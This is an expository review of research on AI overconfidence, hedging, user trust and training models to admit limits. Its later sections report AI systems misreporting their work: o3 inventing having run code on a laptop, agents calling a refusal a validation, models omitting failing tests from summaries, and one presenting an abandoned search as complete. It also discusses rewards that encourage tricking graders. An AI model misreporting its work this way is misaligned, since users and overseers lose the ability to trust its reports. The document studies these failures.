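Users may still have lost a reminder that could help someone who doesn't know that nobody has checked the reply. Sharma and colleagues worry that people will mistake a fluent reply for advice that a clinician has approved, and they want every medical output to carry a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case. But the count of disclaimers leaves out advice to see a doctor, which many people would find more useful than a statement about the model's qualifications. The tests also bypassed the chat apps, which may display their own notice. For a question about two drugs, neither a disclaimer nor an app's notice replaces a sentence such as "I'm not sure whether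 these two interact, so ask a pharmacist before you combine them".

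## How users judge whether an answer can be trusted

In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers had no hedge. A user who can't check such an answer has to judge it by its length, fluency, tone and citations, or by how well the assistant did on earlier questions. In experiments, people who judged answers this way did only slightly better than chance at telling right ones from wrong ones. People do respond to explicit doubt, but it helps them only if the assistant expresses it mostly when it is wrong.

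Fluency is a fair sign of competence in a person, because writing fluently about a drug or a law usually takes some knowledge of it. A language model can write just as fluently without that knowledge. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus compares the ways people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new problem.

### Model confidence and human confidence

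Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's internal confidence reaches the reader. They tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o on short trivia questions, in three steps:

1. They recorded the model's confidence in its answer. For multiple choice, this was the probability of the chosen letter. For trivia, it was P(True), the model's estimate that its own answer was true.
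2. They asked the model to explain the answer.
3. They showed a participant the question and the explanation, but not the model's confidence, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

In the first experiment, 122 people, most with no specialist knowledge of the topics, rated 40 answers each. The table compares the models' confidence with the readers' confidence, using expected calibration error (ECE, lower is better) and AUROC (0.5 is chance).

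| Model | ECE, model | ECE, readers | AUROC, model | AUROC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Participants were much worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not reliably better at this than the rest.

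Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, particularly on multiple choice. This is probably partly because the researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which over-represented hard ones. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a wider sample, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated its accuracy on the selected ones. This selection doesn't explain the low AUROC, which depends only on whether readers trusted right answers more than wrong ones.

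### Length, fluency and tone

For a second experiment, with 179 other participants, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

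Readers were more confident that an answer was right when its explanation was longer, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest.

One reason may be that, as Steyvers and colleagues conjecture, a model that has committed to an answer tends to produce text that supports it. A wrong answer would then get as full a justification as a right one. Models can also produce reasons for doubt on request. Asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When the prompt told it to explain why it wasn't sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions.

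Fluent language can offset a system's errors when people rate it. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, communication scientists at the university found that users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

The users may still have noticed the errors and marked the chatbot down for them, but no more than they marked down the other chatbot for being curt. Whether or not they noticed, a developer who trained an assistant on such ratings would have little reason to prefer the correct chatbot.

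Several studies suggest that a friendly manner can also lead users to trust wrong answers. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong". The conversational style weakened their usual belief that machines lack intuition and judgement. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that a warm manner made people agree more with a chatbot's wrong answers.

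Warmth may be a sign of lower accuracy. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that models trained to be warm made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors on tasks such as giving medical advice, and were about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief. However, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin report in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* that a chatbot's politeness made people less susceptible to its errors.

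People can also feel they have learned something from an answer that isn't true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. People whose model argued for the conspiracy rated it as more informative and reported more trust in AI than people whose model argued against it. Truth still had some advantage, since arguing against the conspiracy produced more large changes in belief. The models were told to persuade and allowed to lie, so the experiment doesn't test ordinary mistakes.

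### Citations and checking

Citations let readers check an answer instead of judging it by how it sounds, but only if they open the sources. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) therefore treat clicking on a source and trusting the answer as separate outcomes in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*.

Many people don't check even when checking is easy. Yazan and colleagues found that people kept relying on chatbot answers despite having fact-checking tools, and that checking depended on the person, with some users always doing it and others never. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news article on what appears to be Liao and Sundar's experiment, reports 477 participants, only about half of whom used the fact-checking option. The option did protect those who used it.

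People who don't know an answer and don't check what an AI tells them can end up worse off than if they had never asked. *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, a Hungarian news report from PCWPlus, describes five experiments by Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro with 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and the AI's advice was often wrong. With the advice, participants gave the right answer a third as often as without it, and were more than twice as sure of themselves. The researchers chose questions on which the AI would mislead people, so these figures don't describe typical use, but they do show that a confident wrong answer can override a person's doubts.

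### What hedges do to reliance

Explicit doubt strongly affects readers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, who found a slight bias against hedges in preference data, also asked people whether they would rely on trivia answers that began with different phrases.

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
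| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Almost nobody relied on an answer that began with "I'm not sure", although a model that hedges this way may still be right fairly often. People relied on "Most likely" at least as often as on "I am sure". A model that used the two hedges interchangeably would therefore get very different reactions to the same level of doubt.

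*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an early trial, suggested that hedges can improve people's decisions. In the trial, 404 people answered medical questions with or without replies from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but…") made participants less confident in the system and less inclined to agree with it. Their answers also became more accurate, because they were less likely to rely on the system when they shouldn't. The paper's summary attributes these benefits particularly to first-person wording, so impersonal hedges seem to help less. Readers may think an impersonal hedge describes medical knowledge in general rather than the particular reply.

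Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if the hedges followed the model's internal confidence $p$. Their rule picks one of the three wordings:

$$\text{wording}=\begin{cases}\text{"I am not sure"} & p\le\theta_1\\ \text{"I am somewhat sure"} & \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{"I am sure"} & p>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so an answer with a confidence of 0.5 should begin with "I am not sure". To test this rule, the researchers reused the ratings from the second experiment, keeping only those where the participant had happened to see the wording that the rule would choose.

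In the ratings that remained, readers' AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.69 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and from 0.60 to 0.65 for PaLM 2. This closed about a third to two-thirds of the gap between the readers and the models. Expected calibration error (ECE) also fell for all three models, for example from 0.264 to 0.150 for GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same ratings, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is. But GPT-3.5's average over all the thresholds they tried (an AUROC of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.20) was still better than its result with default explanations.

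Better judgements of the model didn't lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question after seeing the model's reply, and 82% of the time they chose the same option. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording didn't improve their accuracy, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them which answer is right. Outside an experiment, a doubtful reader could look the answer up or ask someone, so the warning may be more useful there.

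A newer trial, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), tested whether hedges make people reject only wrong answers or trust all answers less. People judged an AI agent's turns in a joint task. In one version, the researchers placed a hedge on every wrong turn and on no others. In another, the agent's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, and 69% of them fell on wrong turns. The table compares how often people accepted these turns with and without the hedge.

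| What placed the hedges | Hedged turns | Accepted without hedge | Accepted with hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the errors | 36 wrong | 59% | 34% |
| The agent's uncertainty | 29 wrong | 57% | 41% |
| The agent's uncertainty | 13 right | 87% | 49% |

When the hedges were perfectly placed, people accepted far fewer wrong turns. Their acceptance of right turns, which had no hedge, hardly changed (79% before and 74% after, a difference that could be due to chance). Hedges can therefore make people doubt the turns they mark without making them much less willing to accept the others.

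The agent's own hedges were much less helpful, even though 29 of the 42 were on wrong turns. With the hedges, a person who judged all 42 turns would accept about 4.6 fewer wrong ones (29 × 16%) and about 4.9 fewer right ones (13 × 38%). The two drops were similar because people had been more willing to accept the right turns to begin with. The drop for wrong turns was also too small to rule out chance.

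The hedges that models add unprompted may be no better. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 64% of hedged answers were wrong, close to the 69% in this trial, though the tasks were different. Hedging a correct answer wastes a little of the user's time if they check it, but does more harm if they discard it.

### Judging by past success

Users also judge an answer by what the assistant has got right before. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a model's performance on one question to predict its performance on others. They call this the human generalization function. For example, someone who sees a model answer college physics questions correctly may expect it to manage elementary mathematics, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

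In one survey, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such pairs of questions, covering 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would change it. The changes were predictable from the text of the questions, which means that people generalise in consistent ways.

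This matters because users choose what to ask. An ordinary test scores a model $f$ on a fixed set of questions, while its performance in use is

$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the model answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $h(x\mid f)$ is the share of the user's questions that are $x$. That share depends on what the user believes the model can do. A model can therefore answer more of the possible questions correctly than another and still give its user more wrong answers.

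Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, even though people learn that first. Suppose a user sees that Model A is limited and gives it only arithmetic, but concludes that Model B is good at all mathematics and asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question.

| | Arithmetic | Single-variable calculus | Multivariable calculus | Right answers in use |
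|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Right | Not asked | Not asked | 100% |
| Model B | Right | Wrong | Right | 67% |

The user's reasoning about Model B fails because the model's abilities don't follow the human order of difficulty. The same reasoning would be sound for a person, since hardly anyone learns multivariable calculus without learning single-variable calculus first. Real models have similar but less clear-cut gaps. The 2024 comparison of 32 models in *Nature* found that even strong models made errors on questions that people consider easy.

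Vafa and colleagues then used their predictions of people's beliefs to evaluate real models. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences, but when the consequences were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes are serious, a careful user asks only what they feel almost certain the model can answer. After a short interaction with a large model, people felt that sure about too many questions.

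The evaluation relied on predicted beliefs, not observations of people using GPT-4 for their own work. Participants also saw only one earlier answer before revising their estimate. Someone who uses an assistant every day could learn its weak spots if they find out when it is wrong.

The more accurate a model is, the fewer chances users have to see it make a mistake. On the hard factual questions of AA-Omniscience, about 13% of the answers that Claude Fable 5.2 attempts are wrong, compared with 56% for GPT-5 a year earlier. If errors are independent, a user who checks ten such answers has about a 25% chance ($0.87^{10}$) of finding no errors with Fable 5.2, and about a 0.03% chance ($0.44^{10}$) with GPT-5. Even if a Fable 5.2 user finds no errors in ten answers, the next answer still has a 13% chance of being wrong.

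## Unreported failures in tasks, code and tool use

People increasingly give assistants whole tasks, such as fixing a bug or searching through documents. They often judge the work by the assistant's closing report, because reading every line of code or repeating the search would remove most of the benefit. If the work has failed and the report doesn't mention it, the user may find out only when something breaks.

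A limit of ability is harder to detect than a missing fact. Whether a model has memorized a birthday is settled before anyone asks, but whether it can repair a program depends on steps it hasn't taken yet, and sometimes on outside obstacles such as a missing file. To signal such a limit, a model has to estimate beforehand whether it can do the task, detect failure during the work, and report that failure at the end. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models overestimated their chances of success, and their confidence in their code was a poor predictor of whether it worked. However, their final reports have become much more honest.

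### Predicting success before and during a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models can predict their own success. Their first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming tasks. The researchers asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each task, and separately had them try it.

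Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, but most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable Llama and GPT models weren't consistently better at forecasting than weaker ones. The Claude models became steadily less overconfident as their capability increased, although most of them ranked the tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

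The second experiment penalized overconfidence. Each model received nine contract offers in a row, each for one programming task. It earned $1 for a success, lost $1 for a failure and could decline at no cost. It also saw the results of its earlier contracts. The researchers chose tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per offer.

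Some models became more careful after failing. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even after repeated failures.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't get better at ranking the tasks, so its profit came from declining more of them. If a model accepts a share $s$ of the tasks it can solve and a share $f$ of those it can't, its average profit in dollars per contract is

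$$\frac{s-f}{2}$$

Suppose a model accepts 97% of the tasks it can solve and 92% of those it can't, and earns 2.5 cents per contract. With the same rough sense of its abilities but a stricter standard, it might accept 60% of the tasks it can solve and 40% of the rest, and earn 10 cents. A model can therefore earn more by declining more often, even if it knows only roughly what it can do.

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The models could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as opening a file or running a test. After each call, the researchers asked the model to estimate the probability that it would eventually succeed. They expected these estimates to improve as the model became familiar with the problem.

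All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' forecasts got better at separating success from failure in the early steps, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve. But their confidence also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail, and in the later steps the separation fell below its starting level. A user who asks such a model for a progress report late in a task may therefore get a less informative answer than one who asks early. Several Sonnet models did better again when the researchers asked them to reflect on their submitted answers.

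The reasoning models in this experiment forecast no better than the others. The researchers had switched reasoning off in the first two experiments because a model could otherwise have solved a short task before giving its forecast. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both much weaker than today's models. The researchers also had no human forecasts on the same tasks to compare with the models' forecasts.

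### How little confidence reveals about code

A model's token probabilities might indicate that a program is failing even when the model's own forecast doesn't. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) looked for such a signal in four open coding models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*. They ran each generated program against a set of tests and computed 17 scores meant to indicate the risk of failure. The scores were based on token probabilities, disagreement among repeated attempts, or another model's assessment of the program.

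They judged each score by the area under the curve (AUC), also called AUROC. Suppose a developer flags every program whose risk score is above some cut-off. As the cut-off varies, the curve plots the share of failing programs flagged against the share of working programs flagged. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Across eight combinations of model and test set, the best of the 17 scores had an AUC between 0.598 and 0.696, and no score was best in all eight. With an AUC of 0.65, a score would mark the working program as riskier in about 35 of 100 pairs of one failing and one working program.

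One of Rathnasuriya and Yang's examples suggests why the signal is so weak. The task required comparing every pair of elements in a list, but the failing program compared only neighbours. CodeLlama gave it about the same confidence as a correct program. Token probabilities measure how likely each token is, given the text before it, and a program that uses the wrong method can still be made up of likely tokens.

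The researchers also checked whether keeping only the programs with the highest average confidence would raise the share that worked. The table shows some of the results. MBPP+ consists of introductory problems, and those in BigCodeBench are harder.

| Model | Test set | All programs that work | Most confident 10% that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | MBPP+ | 46.0% | 65.8% |
| OpenCoder | MBPP+ | 71.2% | 71.1% |
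| CodeLlama | BigCodeBench | 6.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | BigCodeBench | 8.2% | 0% |

CodeLlama's confidence helped identify working programs on easy problems, but on hard ones it did worse than choosing at random. A random tenth of its BigCodeBench programs would have included about seven that worked, but the most confident tenth included none.

Instruction tuning raised confidence in failing programs in both model families compared before and after tuning. In OpenCoder, average confidence in failing MBPP+ programs rose from 0.869 to 0.922. Confidence in working programs rose by a similar amount, so the AUC stayed near chance (0.523 before and 0.509 after). Before tuning, DeepSeek-Coder was more confident in failing programs than in working ones, with an AUC of 0.439. Tuning raised its AUC to 0.565. Tuning doesn't always make confidence less informative, but neither tuned model's confidence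 would have been much use as a warning of failure.

Rescaling the figures doesn't solve the problem either. It lowered the Brier score of CodeLlama's confidence on MBPP+ from 0.459 to 0.248, but forecasting the model's average success rate of 46% for every program would also score 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.248. The rescaled confidence was realistic on average but gave almost no information about whether a particular program was correct. Giving the models an explicit option to decline didn't reliably make them decline the tasks they got wrong.

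These models are small, and the results may not apply to the much larger ones behind commercial coding assistants. Those assistants can also run the programs they write. A failed test is far better evidence of a fault than a low token probability, but the assistant still has to tell the user about it.

### Reports of actions that never took place

In 2025 the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and found that it often described actions it hadn't taken. In one example, summarised by the programming site SegmentFault, o3 wrote that it had timed a piece of code by running it outside ChatGPT and copying the numbers. It specified a 2021 MacBook Pro with 32 GB of memory and Python 3.11.1, but o3 has no laptop and could not have run the code that way. Transluce also found invented actions in o1 and o3-mini.

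Transluce generated many of its test conversations automatically to find such cases, so the conversations don't indicate how often ordinary users would encounter one. But a false report like this may mislead users more than a plain wrong answer, because details like the laptop and the version number look like evidence that someone did the work. A user who would question a number on its own might accept one that comes with an explanation of how it was produced.

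An agent can also report a failure as a partial success. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes agents that offered a tool to outside organisations. After one organisation turned Claude Sonnet 4.5 down, the model told the other agents that the organisation had "declined" the tool but had also "validated" it, and they adopted the claim. AI Digest considers this a reasoning error. Anyone who relied on the later reports could have thought that the organisation had endorsed the tool.

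### Missing images and broken tools

Developers can test for invented results by giving a model a task that can't succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports three such tests, comparing the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3:

- Coding tasks contained an obstacle that the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access.
- Questions required web browsing, but the browsing tool didn't work.
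- Questions referred to a chart, but OpenAI had removed the image.

OpenAI counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, even without an intention to mislead. The table also includes two results for questions without such obstacles. The AbstentionBench figure measures how often the model abstained when it should have.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
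| Impossible coding tasks: deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Broken browsing tool: deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Missing image: deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench: correct abstentions | 44% | 53% |
| SimpleQA: wrong answers | 46% | 40% |

GPT-5 did far better on the first three tests, but OpenAI had trained it on tasks of the same kinds and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The results therefore show that a model can learn this behaviour, but are weaker evidence of how it would respond to an unfamiliar obstacle. Its gains on unanswerable questions and on facts it didn't know were much smaller. It makes sense that training helped more with missing images than with missing facts, because a model can detect a missing image from its input but has much weaker signs that it doesn't know a fact.

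A newer model can also be worse at this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June 2026, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set asks the model to run code, read a file or use a database without giving it the tools to do so. The other refers to something missing, such as an attachment or an earlier conversation. The table shows the share of replies in which the model didn't invent anything.

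| Model | Unavailable tool | Missing reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |

When material was missing, Mythos 5 made something up in nearly one in five replies, about twice as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic connects this with its results on factual questions, where Mythos 5 also tended to attempt an answer instead of declining. Attempting more answers got it more facts right, but a model can't know what is in a file the user forgot to attach. The tool prompts are harder than ordinary requests because Anthropic selected them from cases where an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had invented results.

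### Summaries of failed work

An agent with a working tool and a feasible task may still fail and leave the failure out of its summary. To test this, Anthropic gave models transcripts of coding sessions with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or missing features. It then asked them for a status report or a description of the change. Some requests were neutral, while others began with praise ("Looks like you did a great job!"). Anthropic had chosen sessions in which the original model misled the user, so the transcripts were likely to lead other models to do the same.

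Earlier Claude models failed to mention the problems more than half of the time. Digital Applied's (2026) analysis of the system card gives rates of 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. The largest improvement therefore came before Fable 5. In its own summary for Opus 4.8, Anthropic also describes the model as much less likely than any previous one to leave flawed code unreported.

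Failures may go unreported more often in practice than in these tests, where the rates were about one in 20. The transcripts were shorter than those of real sessions with similar failures, and signs of trouble are easier to overlook in a long session. Each model was also summarising another model's work. Anthropic expects the ranking of the models to hold in real use, but describes its tests of diligence as relatively simple "toy" evaluations.

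A model can report a problem and still play it down. In a related test, Anthropic asked models to add a median to a script that analysed users' ages. The script counted missing ages as zero, which made the average too low. Opus 4.8 corrected the error, told the user that this went slightly beyond the request and explained how to undo it. Mythos 5 warned that the zeros lowered both the average and the median, but called them a "convention" and left them in. A user who skimmed that reply might go on to use the wrong average.

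Evidence from training covers a much wider range of work. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an automated classifier to find training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. These figures are much lower than those for code summaries, partly because nothing presumably went wrong in many of the episodes. The classifier also flags only clear contradictions, so it probably misses vaguer ones.

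A model can accurately report everything it found and still be wrong because it didn't check enough. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an article about Anthropic's review of 886 sessions of internal use, lists among the recurring failures skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. A user who reads "the function returns a list" can't tell whether the model read the function or inferred this from its name.

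### Poor self-knowledge or rewarded completion

The overconfident forecasts look like real errors of self-knowledge. In the contract experiment, the models' decisions were roughly consistent with the probabilities they stated, and those decisions lost them money. If the models had been overstating their confidence just to impress the researchers, they should have declined more contracts than their forecasts implied. Some did, which Barkan and colleagues attribute to risk aversion, but overestimates still explain most of the lost profit.

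Poor self-knowledge is a weaker explanation for the false reports. A failed test or an error message from a browsing tool appears in the model's input, so the model can report it without knowing the extent of its own abilities. OpenAI points to training rewards instead. A model may learn to be overconfident or to "trick" a fallible grader, even when its reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward. If the grader can't distinguish finished work from a convincing claim that the work is finished, both earn the same reward, and admitting failure earns less.

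Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini for the result of a piece of code and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written. When requests like this were beyond it, the model sometimes claimed to have done the work, and its written reasoning frequently indicated that it knew it hadn't. Without that reasoning, an observer couldn't easily have told such a claim from an honest mistake.

Internal activations provide similar but less certain evidence. Anthropic (2026) reports that Mythos 5 once described in detail an image that was missing from the prompt. A tool that translates the model's activations into short phrases repeatedly labeled the description as fabricated. Anthropic warns that this tool can itself make things up, and that its output may reflect concepts the model associates with a situation but does not act on.

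A model could learn to make false reports by imitating human text, even if it is never rewarded for them. People who publish a program's running time have normally run the program, and they often name the computer they used. A model trained on such text can produce a similar report, including the claim that it used a laptop, without having run anything. Similarly, a model trained on answers it didn't know can learn to state facts it doesn't have. Rewards may then determine whether the model keeps making false reports, which would fit the sharp drop in invented image descriptions after OpenAI began rewarding models for admitting that an image was missing.

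Anthropic writes that there is "no bright line" between ignoring a mistake and missing it, but that ignoring becomes more likely as models get better at spotting errors. One of its examples from Mythos 5 may involve both. A user asked for an exhaustive search of a knowledge base, but the model made one tool call and then declared that no relevant papers existed. Readings of its activations referred to running out of its token budget, although it had 2.43 million tokens left. If those readings are right, the model was wrong about its budget and also presented an abandoned search as a complete one. Saying that it had searched only once would have warned the user, even if the model had still been wrong about its budget.

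## Training and product changes that make models admit limits

OpenAI reduced GPT-5's invented image descriptions by rewarding the model for admitting that an image was missing. The same approach can work for missing facts, but the prompt doesn't show which facts a model lacks, so developers need a way to match the admissions to what that model doesn't know. Methods published since 2023 do this through the labels on training examples, the reward, or a separate check on each answer. Several of them remove a large share of wrong answers, along with some right ones, on questions like those used in training, but they are less dependable on new subjects.

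### Labelling questions by what the model knows

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, proposed an early version of this idea. They built the training data in four steps:

1. Have the base model answer every training question once.
2. Put the questions it answered correctly in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set.
3. Write out each question with its correct answer, then add "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?"
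4. End the example with "I am sure" if the question is in the certain set and "I am unsure" if it isn't.

The model then trains on these examples in the usual way. After it answers a new question, it receives the same follow-up question and replies "sure" or "unsure", so the user can get a warning along with the answer. A variant replaces the answer itself with an expression of uncertainty.

Zhang and colleagues tested the R-Tuning method on three sets of questions that nobody could properly answer, such as ones about made-up concepts. LLaMA-7B declined 95% to 99% of them after R-Tuning, compared with 18% to 35% after ordinary training, even though the ordinary model's prompt allowed it to decline. But these sets contain no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

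R-Tuning had mixed results on answerable questions from new subject areas. The researchers scored how well each model's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones, on a scale up to 100. On a set of factual questions, R-Tuning raised LLaMA-13B's score from 64 to 77 but lowered LLaMA-7B's from 78 to 75.

The labels are fixed before training starts, so if the model later learns a fact, its examples still teach it to be unsure of that fact. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it scores the answers the model gives at each point in training.

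### Rewards with three outcomes

A right-or-wrong reward treats an abstention like an error. A developer can instead set three rewards, $r_{\text{right}}$, $r_{\text{wrong}}$ and $r_{\text{abstain}}$. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns $p\,r_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{wrong}}$ on average. This is more than the reward for abstaining when

$$p \;>\; \frac{r_{\text{abstain}}-r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{right}}-r_{\text{wrong}}}$$

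*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 50%. If an abstention earns the same as a wrong answer, this threshold is 0. The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks follow the same formula.

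In the earlier example, eight attempts at one problem produced one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions. With the change, the average reward is (1 − 3) / 8 = −0.25, which reverses the direction of training.

| Attempts | Reward | Difference from the average | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right answer | 1 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| 3 wrong answers | −1 | −0.75 | −2.25 |
| 4 abstentions | 0 | +0.25 | +1.00 |

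The four answers total −1 and the four abstentions +1, so training moves the model towards abstaining. It still reinforces the single right answer more strongly than any other attempt, which encourages the model to keep improving.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied retrieved documents with each question. The table gives percentages of test questions, with the last column calculated from the other two.

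| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the published model | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Correct example answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning, with "I don't know" as the label | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 |
| Reward of −1 for declining | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Reward of 0 for declining (TruthRL) | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

The last two rows differ only in the reward for declining. Raising it from −1 to 0 removed about 20 wrong answers and 4 right ones per hundred questions. On a subset so hard that almost no method got anything right, TruthRL declined 84.5% of the questions, while the version with a reward of −1 for declining gave wrong answers to nearly all of them.

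The researchers also varied the reward for declining. The threshold in the table follows from the formula, and the shares of correct answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Reward for declining | Threshold for answering | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best choice, but that conclusion depends on their main score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives no credit for abstentions. If an abstention is worth half a right answer to the user, the model trained with 0.5 scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

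Wei and colleagues also tested a reward of 1 for declining questions that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. This lowered the average score from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the fixed labels, which aren't updated as the model's knowledge changes during training. R-Tuning's labels have the same problem.

### Rewards for stated confidence

Declining gives the user no answer at all, even when the model had a fair chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

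$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

If the answer has a true probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr] = 2pq-q^2 = p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model should also pick the answer most likely to be right. Artificial Analysis uses the same formula, on a different scale, to score models in its Decision Index.

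Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can score well on calibration by deliberately answering wrongly with 0% confidence. The first term of the reward, which credits correct answers, removes this incentive when the penalty is the squared error, but not when it is logarithmic. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

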